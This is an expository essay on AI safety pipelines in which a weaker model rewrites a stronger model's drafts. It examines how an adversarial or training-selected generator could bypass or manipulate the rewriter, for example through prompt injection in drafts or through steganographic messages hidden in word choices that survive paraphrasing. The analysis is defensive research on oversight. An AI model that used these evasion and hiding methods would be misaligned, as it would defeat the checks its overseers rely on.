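# Can a capable AI model bypass or manipulate the model that rewrites its output?

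## The generator, the rewriter and what could go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. In most chat products, the user reads one model's answer directly. Some systems add a second model, usually a smaller one, that rewrites the answer, and the user sees only the rewritten version. Developers do this to make answers safer or easier to read. The model that writes the draft is called the upstream model, or generator, and the model that rewrites it is called the rewriter, or corrector.

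The practice of having one model generate text and another rewrite it is older than today's models. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an early version called Self-Corrector, in which an off-the-shelf generator wrote a first attempt and a separate corrector learned to improve it, over several rounds if necessary. The corrector also worked on generators larger than its own, which explains much of the appeal. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same division to safety. This work assumes that the upstream model is not working against the rewriter. Without that assumption, it is much less clear what the rewriting step protects against.

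### One question through the pipeline

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, studied a rewriter whose inputs are easy to trace. Their upstream models were agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as file readers and search engines. In one of their scripted requests, a person asks for a few feasible ways to bring a small model close to a large one at answering questions about long documents. Claude Opus 5 makes 41 tool calls to search for papers, run simulated studies and write notes, then drafts a reply. The draft mentions "R07" and "R09", which are labels a literature index gave to two papers, and a setting from the agent's own notes. The person has seen none of these and cannot make sense of them.

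In the rewriting experiment, drafts of this kind go to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. The rewriter receives the request, the draft and the full record of the agent's work, including tool outputs. It is instructed to answer the latest message first and to define every name the user has not seen before. It writes one new version, which the user would read in place of the draft in a deployed system. For example, it replaced "read_file truncates at ~8k characters" with an explanation that the file-viewing tool cuts off long files at about that length.

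Other designers give the rewriter less context. Ji and colleagues supply only the question and the draft. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested a paraphraser (a rewriter that changes the wording and keeps the meaning) both with and without the question. With less context, the rewriter has less to check the draft against. But much of the extra context also comes from the upstream model, so a rewriter that uses it is partly checking the draft against that model's own output. When Jiang and colleagues traced the private labels in bad replies, they found that 53% had first appeared in the agent's own files, its saved memory or the commands it had sent to tools.

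The upstream model may never receive the rewritten text. Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation describes a deployed system in which a different model summarises Claude's reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning does not see the summary. Users never see the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. At most, Anthropic shows them the summary. The answer arrives in a separate block, so the summariser rewrites only part of the text that leaves the system.

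### Rewriters, monitors and refusal filters

A monitor also reads drafts before release, but it returns a verdict and leaves the text alone. For example, the system in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs each of an agent's tool calls through a series of checks that can return only "pass" or "deny", and a single "deny" stops the call. Llama Guard, an example in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), is a model that classifies a chat system's inputs and outputs. A draft that a monitor approves goes out exactly as the upstream model wrote it. A refusal filter also replaces a rejected draft with a stock apology. A rewriter produces the released text itself, even when it copies most of the draft.

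A rewriter's mistakes have different consequences from a monitor's. If a monitor misses a harmful draft, the whole draft gets out, including any pattern in the choice of words. A rewriter that misses the same harm may still scramble the pattern. But a rewriter can also spoil good drafts, which a monitor would leave intact. A rewriter also raises no alarm when it softens something dangerous, so unless somebody keeps the drafts and compares them with the rewrites, the operator may not learn that the upstream model is producing dangerous material.

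There is a theoretical argument for the more active kind of check. A monitor that can only release or refuse must decide each case immediately, and when it cannot tell whether something is an attack, it must either obstruct legitimate work or let attacks through. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor able to hold an action back and insert it later can enforce strictly more rules. This formal result concerns agents' actions and does not transfer directly to prose, but a rewriter has a similar middle option because it can remove one bad paragraph and release the rest. To do that, it has to understand the draft well enough to replace part of it, which is harder than giving a verdict.

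### Why the rewriter is usually the weaker model

The most obvious reason to use a smaller model as the rewriter is to save time and money, because the user waits and pays for both models on every answer. Editing is also easier than answering. Ji and colleagues argue that a corrector needs far less capacity than a model that answers from scratch, because it can concentrate on what is wrong with a finished draft.

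The other reason is trust. Roger and Greenblatt were worried about steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. They wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message, so that it could not choose to preserve it. In most of their experiments, they therefore used GPT-4 for the hiding schemes and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo for the paraphrasing. People who choose a weaker model often also hope that it is less capable of pursuing some aim of its own, and that its owner can test it more thoroughly.

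The hope is reasonable, but it concerns the rewriter's honesty, not its competence. A model too weak to read a secret code may also be too weak to recognize dangerous chemistry or notice that a program doesn't do what its description says. A wider capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between the upstream model and the rewriter, makes the rewriter less likely to collude with the upstream model but more likely to miss harmful output.

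### Mistaken, selected and adversarial generators

How much any of this matters depends on where the bad drafts come from.

A mistaken generator writes bad drafts because it lacks information or phrases things badly. Its errors have no particular connection to the rewriter's weaknesses. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote "R07" because it kept using a label from its own notes, not to get something past DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the evidence that rewriters help comes from generators of this kind.

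A selected generator is one whose training favoured drafts that got past the rewriter. Suppose a developer scores answers after the rewriter has edited them and trains the upstream model on the scores. If some drafts keep their faults through the edit and still score well, training makes drafts like them more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the model having any concept of a rewriter. Roger and Greenblatt describe a related pressure, in which training rewards correct answers but may penalise some of the reasoning that leads to them, for being too long or for displeasing the user. A model that kept the useful steps in disguised form would then score higher. They thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to be doing this on mathematics and logic problems, but expected the risk to grow as models became more capable.

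An adversarial generator chooses its drafts to defeat the rewriter. This is an assumption made for security analysis, not a finding about any deployed model. The computer security consultant James Anderson made the same kind of assumption about people when the US Air Force asked him how users with different security clearances could safely share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), he called the threat a "malicious user" and did not ask whether that user was a foreign agent or merely disgruntled, because the defence had to be the same.

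The assumption is useful for generators for much the same reason. A rewriter that works on every draft an adversarial generator could write will also work on drafts from a mistaken or selected one, so nobody has to determine the model's goals. The assumption is also pessimistic, because a rewriter that fails under it could still handle unintentional errors well for years.

### What computer security asks of a checkpoint

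Anderson's complaint about the computers of his day was that their designers had imagined only a benign environment. As he put it in the study's first volume, the existing controls were there to "contain accidents or errors". His remedy, set out by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was the reference monitor: a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. He required three things of the mechanism:

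- It must always be invoked. If the check is ever suspended for some program, that program becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subjects can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

One of his examples was a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with this memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

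A model bypasses its rewriter when some of its output reaches the world without passing through the rewriter. Security engineers call the rule against this "complete mediation", and it is easy to break. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three widely used coding agents and found checks that covered one tool but not another that could do the same job.

Manipulating a rewriter violates the requirement that it be tamper-proof, although the match is less exact here because Anderson was thinking of a user who alters the checking program. An upstream model can manipulate the rewriter through the draft, without access to the rewriter's code or parameters, because the rewriter has to read the draft and what a model writes depends on everything it reads. The draft might contain text that the rewriter follows as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection, or it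 might present a dangerous claim as so routine that the rewriter leaves it in. Li and colleagues similarly note that a monitor that is itself a model is outside the agent but "not outside the ...".

A rewriter that is neither bypassed nor manipulated can still pass along harm because it does not recognise it. Anderson's demand for complete analysis applies here, but a language model cannot currently meet it. Li and colleagues give only partial credit for verifiability to any check whose correctness depends on a model. The checks in *Causality Laundering* are easier to verify because they follow fixed rules that a person can examine one layer at a time. But fixed rules can fail too, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* concedes that its verifiable component is a pattern matcher that an adversary can get around. A rule simple enough to verify is also usually too simple to judge an essay.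 A rewriter can judge an essay but is too complex to verify fully, so its defenders have to argue from test results.

### Average performance and security

Suppose a developer tests a rewriter on 1,000 harmful drafts and it fixes 95% of them. Fifty harmful answers get through, which is a good result for many purposes.

Now suppose the fifty were all of one kind, B, which the rewriter never fixes, and the other 950 were of another kind, A, which it always fixes. The 95% figure then depends on the mix of drafts in the test as much as on the rewriter. With the same rewriter, an upstream model that writes equal numbers of each kind gets 500 of its 1,000 harmful drafts through, and one that writes only B gets all 1,000 through. An adversarial generator might write only B from the start, and a selected one could drift toward B over the course of training.

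Let q(d) be the share of harmful drafts that are of kind d, and m(d) the chance that the rewriter leaves such a draft harmful. The share of harmful drafts that become harmful answers is then the sum of q(d) × m(d) over all kinds. A test measures this sum for the q of its test set. After deployment, the rewriter still determines m, but the generator determines q. The tightest upper bound that holds for every possible generator is therefore the largest m(d) among all the drafts it could write, and one can infer very little about that maximum from an average.

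This argument holds only if the rewriter's misses can be predicted from the draft. If the rewriter failed at random on 5% of drafts, whatever they contained, a generator would gain nothing by choosing its drafts carefully. It could still gain by trying repeatedly, since 14 independent attempts at the same harm would give it about a 51% chance of getting at least one through. Real rewriters' misses are probably partly random and partly predictable. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the rewriter's benefit depended on which model wrote the drafts, even though the drafts' faults were honest mistakes. The same rewriter with the same instructions cut the share of unusable replies from 72% to 47% for Claude Opus 5 and from 25% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not reduce it for one of the eight upstream models.

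*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports one of the best average results. It used a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to rewrite bad medical advice from a set of training data, and the average badness score assigned by a judge model fell from 81.0 to 1.7. Fourteen of the rewrites, or 0.8%, still scored above 50. That is excellent for cleaning a dataset, but nobody had written the original answers with this rewriter in mind. The 0.8% therefore can't predict how often a generator would succeed if it had learned what those fourteen had in common, if anything.

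Attacking one's own system provides limited evidence that it is secure. Anderson observed that when a team of testers tries to break in and fails, the system's security remains unknown, because the testers may have missed a route. Roger and Greenblatt went well beyond an average-case test by building the strongest hiding schemes they could, but they left out schemes aimed at the paraphraser's own weaknesses. They reasoned that a developer would train the paraphraser after freezing the generator, so the generator could not adapt to it. That reasoning does not hold if the developer keeps training the generator after the paraphraser is in place.

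## How a small model learns to correct a larger one

Ji and colleagues trained their corrector, Aligner, in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had each size correct the output of the same eleven upstream models, which ranged from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, to OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. All of these models are now several generations old, but researchers still build on Aligner's design and compare newer correctors with it.

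### The training data

Each training example has three parts: a question x, a draft answer y and a corrected answer c. The roughly 27,000 questions came from public collections, some of which include deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. Open models such as Alpaca and Llama 2 wrote the drafts. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. If a draft already met the standards for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, it also served as the corrected answer. The final set has 50,000 examples.

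GPT-4 was prompted to neutralise the draft, add no outside information and make "as few modifications as possible". In the prompt's example, someone asks how to embarrass a person who embarrassed them. The draft recommends letting the matter go but then lists some petty forms of revenge. The correction keeps the recommendation and drops the list, but it also rewords nearly everything, despite the instruction to make few modifications.

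### The loss and the composed system

Training adjusts the rewriter so that, once it has read a question and a draft, it assigns a high probability to the correction. If μ(c | y, x) is that probability, the training loss is

L = −E[log μ(c | y, x)]

where E is the average over the training examples. The loss would be zero if the rewriter were certain of every correction, and it grows as the corrections become less probable. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the input. According to Ji and colleagues, it takes a change to one line of existing training code.

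The upstream model does not appear in the loss. A developer can therefore train Aligner once and put it behind any model, including one whose parameters are secret.

The user, however, gets the output of both models together. To find the probability of a particular released answer, one has to count every draft that could have led to it. If π(y | x) is the probability that the upstream model writes draft y, then

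π′(c | x) = Σ μ(c | y, x) · π(y | x)

with the sum running over all possible drafts. Suppose the upstream model writes draft A 70% of the time and draft B 30% of the time. The rewriter turns A into a certain good answer in 90% of cases, and B into the same answer in 20%. The user then sees the good answer 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 69% of the time.

Ji and colleagues use this sum to justify their loss. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so draft A alone guarantees the good answer a probability of at least 63%. Taking negative logarithms turns this lower bound on the probability into an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. L is the only part of that bound that depends on the rewriter, so lowering L pushes the whole system toward the corrections.

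The argument covers only drafts like those in the training data. An adversarial upstream model that always wrote B would cut the good answer's share from 69% to 20%. A low L gives no assurance for drafts unlike anything in the training set.

### Copying before correcting

A model trained only on corrections might learn to change everything. To guard against this, Ji and colleagues first train the model to reproduce the draft unchanged, in a warm-up stage, and then train it on the corrections. They took the idea from image-recognition networks whose layers learn an adjustment to their input instead of a whole new output. They tried warm-ups that used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. The warm-up improved the final results, but they could not determine which share was best.

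*GGC* (2026) raises the same concern about a corrector for database queries. It suggests that including some already correct queries in the training data can help the corrector leave correct queries unchanged.

The trained Aligner can change a draft to varying degrees, from copying it to rewriting it heavily. Ji and colleagues found a direction in its internal activations that controls the amount of change. Pushing the activations one way along this direction produced straight copies of the draft, and pushing them the other way produced heavy rewriting. The amount of change rose almost linearly with the size of the push. When they compared a copied answer with a corrected one, the activity along this direction differed mostly in the model's early layers. They concluded that the early layers determine how much to change, based on the quality of the draft, and the later layers make the changes.

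The published examples of Aligner's corrections include both small edits and complete rewrites. When a user demanded a social security number from Llama2-70B-Chat to steal its identity, the model refused. The 7B Aligner repeated the first two sentences of the refusal word for word and changed only the advice that followed. When Alpaca-7B answered a question about hurting someone without being arrested, Aligner discarded the whole answer.

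A rewriter trained like this keeps most of any draft that looks acceptable, including its claims, its order and much of its wording. This is useful when the generator has simply made a mistake, since most of the draft is probably fine. But an adversarial generator would produce drafts that look acceptable, and Aligner changes those drafts least.

### Results with GPT-4 upstream

The table gives the scores for GPT-4's answers after correction, relative to the same answers before correction. BeaverTails is a set of 700 prompts in 14 categories of harm, HarmfulQA is another collection of harmful questions, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people commonly get wrong.

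| Rewriter | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Reliability, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | +28.6% | +29.2% | +8.0% | −0.5% |
| 7B | +25.8% | +28.0% | +18.6% | −1.2% |
| 13B | +25.1% | +20.1% | +33.9% | −0.2% |

With GPT-4 upstream, the smallest rewriter did best on harmlessness, but this result is probably specific to GPT-4. Averaged over all eleven upstream models, the BeaverTails gain rose slightly with rewriter size, from 19.7% for the 2B model to 21.2% and 24.5% for the larger two. Either way, the 2B model got most of the benefit. Helpfulness depended much more on rewriter size, at least with GPT-4 upstream.

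None of the three rewriters made GPT-4 more truthful. This may be partly because a small model can recognise an objectionable answer but doesn't know enough to catch a strong model's factual errors. The reliability of Alpaca-7B, a weaker model, rose by 10% to 17%. But Llama2-70B-Chat also gained around 10%, even with the 2B rewriter, so a small model can still correct some of a much larger model's mistakes.

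Judges compared each corrected answer with its draft. Each percentage is the share of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the share it lost, with ties counted in the total. A score of 28.6% could mean that 40% of the answers got better, 11.4% got worse and the rest stayed level. The score doesn't measure how many answers were harmful before or after correction.

GPT-4 and human annotators judged the results. GPT-4 had also written the drafts and a large part of the training corrections. As a judge, it was instructed to declare as few ties as possible. This seems to have inflated the numbers only a little. For the 2B rewriter, human judges put the harmlessness gain at 25.4%, while GPT-4 put it at 29.2%.

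I would worry more about what counted as a win.

GPT-4 often refused in a single sentence, which is harmless. When asked to recommend brothels in Tokyo, it said it couldn't assist. The 13B Aligner expanded this into a paragraph of explanation that suggested other ways to meet people. On average, correction lengthened GPT-4's answers by 61% and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, while it shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's by 26%. Some of GPT-4's gain in harmlessness therefore probably came from fuller refusals rather than from the removal of dangerous content.

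Correcting GPT-4's answers with a separate model, the 7B Aligner, raised harmlessness by 26.9%, compared with 15.3% when GPT-4 critiqued and revised its own answers. However, self-critique improved helpfulness more.

No upstream model in these tests tried to defeat the rewriter. Many of the user prompts were hostile, but the models drafted their answers as they would have without a rewriter. The same is true of the upstream models paired with the other correctors described below.

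### How often the corrector copies harm

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested which answers various models classified as harmful. Aligner kept returning edited answers instead of a yes or no, so they compared its output with its input. If the two were similar enough, they counted the answer as one Aligner had classified as safe.

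By this measure, the 7B Aligner substantially changed 84.9% of the harmful answers in the BeaverTails test and left the other 15% more or less unchanged. The paper's other figures imply that it also left about 69% of the harmless answers largely intact. The test answers were fairly similar to Aligner's training data, since Alpaca-7B wrote them and Aligner had trained on drafts from the same model.

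The 15% figure is rough, since a different similarity measure gives 21%. An answer can also stay similar overall while losing its one dangerous sentence, or change a lot and still be harmful.

Azmat and colleagues tested another 7B corrector, ethical-aligner, that changed 99% of the harmful answers. It did so by changing almost everything, harmless answers included. Judges preferred its versions to the BeaverTails originals only 63% of the time, against 95% for Aligner, so heavy rewriting did not by itself make answers safer. (The three judge models often disagreed with one another, so small differences in these win rates mean little.)

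### Detecting first, then correcting

The IBM group's own corrector, granite-aligner, first classifies an answer as harmful or harmless, and passes it on unchanged if it classifies it as harmless. On BeaverTails, 92% of the answers it flagged were harmful, but it missed a third of the harmful answers. Judges preferred its corrections more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't account for the harmful answers it missed and so never corrected.

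*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) divides the work further, between a router and a set of correctors. The router sorts the draft into one of six categories (profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm) or finds no harm. If it finds harm, a corrector trained for that category writes a new answer. The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to the model that wrote the draft. They reuse the computation the model has already done, so the wait for the first word stays about the same as a conversation gets longer.

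The router's F1 score was above 80% on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of cases the router finds with the share of its classifications that are right. Even the version with 2 billion parameters matched or beat general-purpose models with up to 12 billion.

The quality of the corrections varied more. With the 2B version on BeaverTails, a Llama judge rated the new answer better than the draft in 97% of the cases involving violence, but only 56% of those involving sexual content. An ordinary 2B Granite model, given only a prompt to correct the answer and no special training, scored 100% and 88%. The special training may therefore have added little to the quality of the corrections, and Campbell and colleagues note that the Granite models without it performed about as well.

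They also acknowledge that the router picks only one harm per draft, although a real answer may contain several. The correctors share nearly all their parameters with the generator and start from its internal computation, so they lack the independence that people hope to get from a separate, weaker rewriter. Giving up that independence is a reasonable trade if the generator is merely mistaken, but if the generator is adversarial, it is a more basic problem than the router's limit.

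### Other recent correctors

Several other systems first decide whether a draft needs correcting. *Carolina Guide* (2026), a university assistant for questions about academic policy, corrects drafts with minor violations and rejects those with major ones. *SafeBehavior* (2025) revises only the answers that a model cannot confidently classify as safe or unsafe. *RISA* (2026) looks for two errors, refusing a harmless request and complying with a harmful one, and leaves all other answers alone. In each of these systems, a draft that passes the first check reaches the user word for word, as it would with a monitor.

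*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects each sentence as the upstream model writes it. The corrector copies or rewrites the sentence, and the upstream model continues from the corrected version. The user can start reading after the first sentence, which cut the initial wait to a tenth of Aligner's.

With a 2B corrector behind Llama2-70B-Chat, seven rounds of correction raised helpfulness by 41.2% and harmlessness by 36.0%, but the results varied widely between rounds. After two rounds, harmlessness was 32.7% worse than without the corrector, which Lou and colleagues attributed to unstable evaluation. The design shows the upstream model each correction while it is still writing. An honest model can use the corrections to improve the rest of its answer, but an adversarial one would learn what the corrector changes and what it leaves.

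Developers can also intervene before the model writes a draft. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activations whenever they match patterns associated with harmful answers. In one test on Qwen3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 87% to 31%, while refusals on prompts that had originally received safe answers barely changed. Unlike a text rewriter, this method requires access to the model's internals.

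### How much of the draft survives

The formula for the composed system has two extreme cases. If the rewriter copies every draft, π′ equals π and the user gets the upstream model's answers. If the rewriter ignores the draft and answers the question itself, μ no longer depends on y, the probabilities of the drafts add up to 1, and π′(c | x) is just μ(c | x). The answer then uses none of the upstream model's knowledge. Practical rewriters fall between these extremes.

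| Method | What usually survives from the draft | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Most of the wording and the meaning | Harm outside the edited passages remains |
| Full paraphrase | The meaning, and often the order of points | A harmful meaning survives along with the rest |
| Fresh regeneration | Nothing, if the rewriter sees only the question | The strong model's work is lost |

The best direct comparison of light and heavy rewriting uses short toxic sentences, not AI drafts. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), a small Qwen model rewrote 60 of these sentences twice. It was allowed to change only the words marked as harmful in one version, and to rephrase the whole sentence while preserving its meaning in the other. Thirty-one people compared the results and favoured the full rewrite for 39 sentences and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for the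 other six.

The local edits tended to leave the harm in place. One removed the swear word from an insult but kept "You're a waste of space." Another kept nearly every word of a rebuke about a dumb comment but reversed its point by changing "dumb" to "thoughtful." Full rewrites tended to remove more than the harm. One turned an accusation of lying into a polite proposal to clear up a misunderstanding, and most of the judges preferred the local edit.

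Park also ran five models on a larger set of 300 sentences and used software to score toxicity and similarity to the original. In the local-editing condition, the more of the original a model kept, the less toxicity it removed, across all five models. Mistral 7B kept the least and removed the most, while Qwen3 8B kept the most and removed about half as much as Mistral. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if harm lies in what a sentence means as well as in particular words.

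Paraphrasing a whole draft changes more of its wording than correcting parts of it does, which matters if the wording carries a hidden message, as in Roger and Greenblatt's experiments. But a good paraphrase preserves the draft's meaning, including any false claim or dangerous instruction.

Regeneration removes both, provided the rewriter never sees the draft. In practice it usually does, and the training data then largely determine how much of the draft it keeps. As corrections, Campbell and colleagues used separate safe answers to the same questions rather than edited drafts, and for BeaverTails they paired every unsafe answer with every safe one. Training on such pairs gives the corrector no particular reward for keeping anything from the draft, so it probably learns something close to replacement. Their system therefore largely replaces a draft when the router detects harm and releases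 it unchanged when the router does not.

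## How much hidden information survives a paraphrase

A model could hide a message in its choice of words for another program or a later copy of itself to read. A full paraphrase replaces most of those words, and researchers have tried to measure how much of the message survives, using a framework based on a puzzle about two prisoners.

### Wardens who read and wardens who alter

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything in code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. According to Ross Anderson and Fabien Petitcolas in *On the Limits of Steganography* (1998), the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors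 in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side had to make sure that the other's sensors weren't secretly sending more than that.

A rewriter is like a prison warden who changes the letters he reads, whereas a monitor only reads them. Desmedt (1988) introduced the term "active warden" for the first kind in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*. His example involves a treaty under which an observation post abroad has to prove that its reports are genuine. The proof uses numbers that the post picks, so the post could hide information in its choice. In Desmedt's scheme, the host country acts as the warden and multiplies these numbers by random ones before passing them on. The receiver can still verify the report, but the numbers no longer reveal anything about the post's choices. The post could still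 send one bit by making the procedure fail, but the warden would notice.

The scheme works because the warden can randomise the numbers without damaging the proof. More generally, Anderson and Petitcolas argue that the warden can replace everything except the legitimate content with noise if he understands the communication as well as the prisoners do and that content separates cleanly from the rest.

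Meaning and wording are harder to separate in prose. In one story, a postal censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept the meaning, but the exact word apparently mattered to the recipient. The other half of the condition is also doubtful, because a rewriter usually understands less than the model whose drafts it rewrites.

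### Why altering can work when detection fails

A warden who only reads has to notice that something is wrong, and how hard that is depends on how closely letters with a hidden message resemble ordinary ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made this precise. Let P_C(x) be the probability that Alice sends text x when she is hiding nothing, and P_S(x) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding a message. The relative entropy between the two distributions is

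D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂[P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

The value of ε limits how well any detector can work. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 93% for ε = 0.1. If Alice sends a hundred independent letters, each with ε = 0.1, the values add up to 10 and the minimum fraction he misses drops to about 0.1%, so a warden who considers the letters together may eventually catch her. If D is exactly zero, more letters don't help him.

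These results assume that everyone knows what ordinary messages look like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails for the reasoning that language models write. Collecting a sample of reasoning without hidden messages requires already knowing which texts contain them, which is what the detector is meant to determine. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models that a sample from one may not show what is normal for another.

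An active warden doesn't need to know what ordinary text looks like. Cachin's definition only concerns whether a reader can tell texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones, so a scheme can be perfectly secure under it and still fail if someone changes a few words. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn note in *Provably Secure Steganography* that a warden with unlimited power could replace every letter sent with a new, ordinary one, which would destroy any hidden message whether or not he suspected it was there.

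Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, compared rewriting everything with rewriting only what a detector had flagged. They hid messages in the word choices of answers from two open models with 7 billion parameters. Some messages were dense, with one bit in each word or word fragment, and others were sparse, with only one to four bits in the whole answer. A 2B Gemma model did the rewriting, with instructions to keep the meaning and change the wording. The detector had two settings, a sensitive one and a cautious one that rarely raised false alarms.

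| Out of 104 answers of each kind | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Sparse messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean answers rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Every column used the same rewriter. It could destroy nearly every sparse message, but the cautious detector sent it only one.

A message counts as destroyed here if the receiver could not recover all of it, so part of a destroyed message might still have got through. The dense messages seem not to have got through even in part. After rewriting, the decoder returned only a small share of their bits, and 469 of the 946 returned were correct, about as many as guessing would produce.

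Many of the correctors in the previous section also check a draft first and release it unchanged if it passes. They would probably do even worse against hidden messages than the cautious detector did, because they check for harmful content and a harmless answer can contain a hidden message. Rewriting every draft avoids this problem but risks damaging good answers.

Dimgba and Williams also tried adding randomness to the rewriter's word choices. This made no clear difference, with 10 of 312 randomised rewrites leaving a sparse message intact. In another test, with the sensitive setting, they let a simulated attacker switch between dense and sparse messages after each failure. By the last round, this attacker was recovering 19 bits per round, compared with 10 for one that never changed its approach, but with only 48 answers the difference was not statistically significant.

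### The most that a receiver can recover

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any receiver can learn after a rewrite. Let M be the hidden message, A₁ the draft, A₂ the rewrite and M̂ the receiver's reconstruction of the message. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If each step depends on the message only through the result of the step before, then

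I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; A₂) ≤ I(M; A₁)

Processing a text can remove information about the hidden message but can't add any. If a draft carries 30 bits of the message and the rewrite retains 2, no decoder can recover more than 2 bits on average from the rewrite, and rewriting it again can't restore the other 28.

The condition is easy to violate. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the rewriter read the agent's whole working record as well as its draft. If the upstream model had written part of a message in its notes, the rewriter could have copied it from there. For such a system, A₁ has to stand for everything the upstream model can put in the rewriter's input.

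Cachin's version of the data processing inequality, which uses relative entropy, shows that processing two kinds of text in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. A paraphrase may therefore remove evidence of a hidden message as well as the message. An operator who wants to catch hidden messages as well as destroy them should run the detector on the original drafts.

The inequality doesn't determine how much a particular rewriter removes, since a rewriter that copies every draft also satisfies it and removes nothing. Measuring the loss requires hiding messages in drafts, paraphrasing the drafts and counting how much of the hidden information is left.

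### Roger and Greenblatt's experiment

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt tested how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. An encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer with the bits hidden in it. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder given the hiding scheme tried to recover the bits from the new version. They also had a model judge the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing. They reasoned that training would eliminate a hiding scheme that spoiled the answers, and that a paraphraser that spoiled them would be of little use.

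Roger and Greenblatt wrote their own encoders and decoders, as programs that could call language models, because training a model to hide messages well would have been expensive and might have missed the best methods. Some schemes slightly shifted word probabilities throughout an answer, and others prompted the model to work the message into some feature of the text. The longest messages were 30 bits. The encoder and decoder could use a scheme fixed in advance and carry out long calculations, so the results may overstate what a model could do unaided.

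The experiments used 256 varied instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 mathematics questions from the AQUA-RAT dataset. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased GPT-4's answers using two prompts. One asked it to keep all the information, while the other also gave it the question and told it to keep only what was relevant.

In almost every case, fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer survived the paraphrase. The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 bytes, and Roger and Greenblatt summarised the result as at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Two bits is about 0.3% of the entropy in an AlpacaEval answer from Llama2-7B-Chat, which contained about 783 bits, roughly the number of free yes-or-no choices that went into writing it.

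The schemes that got more than 1 bit through also damaged the answers most. One of them tended to put the message in an invented name or abbreviation, which the paraphraser often couldn't distinguish from real content. Suppose a text contains n bits hidden in this way, and the paraphraser and the decoder each detect them independently with probability q. The bits get through when the decoder detects them and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is roughly nq(1 − q). With 30 hidden bits, this gives 7.5 bits at q = 0.5 and 2.7 bits at q = 0.9. The paraphraser has to detect the hidden bits nearly every time to block the message, because some information gets through even if the decoder only succeeds occasionally.

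Roger and Greenblatt tried penalising answers that looked suspicious to another model. This ruled out the most blatant cases, but an encoder that took the penalty into account still got an average of 2 bits through with only a small loss of quality.

How much paraphrasing reduced quality depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, it cut the rate at which answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat a reference answer by 8%. On the mathematics questions the loss was very small, and GPT-3.5's paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. These paraphrases also scored better than new explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so GPT-3.5 was evidently using GPT-4's work and not just answering the questions itself.

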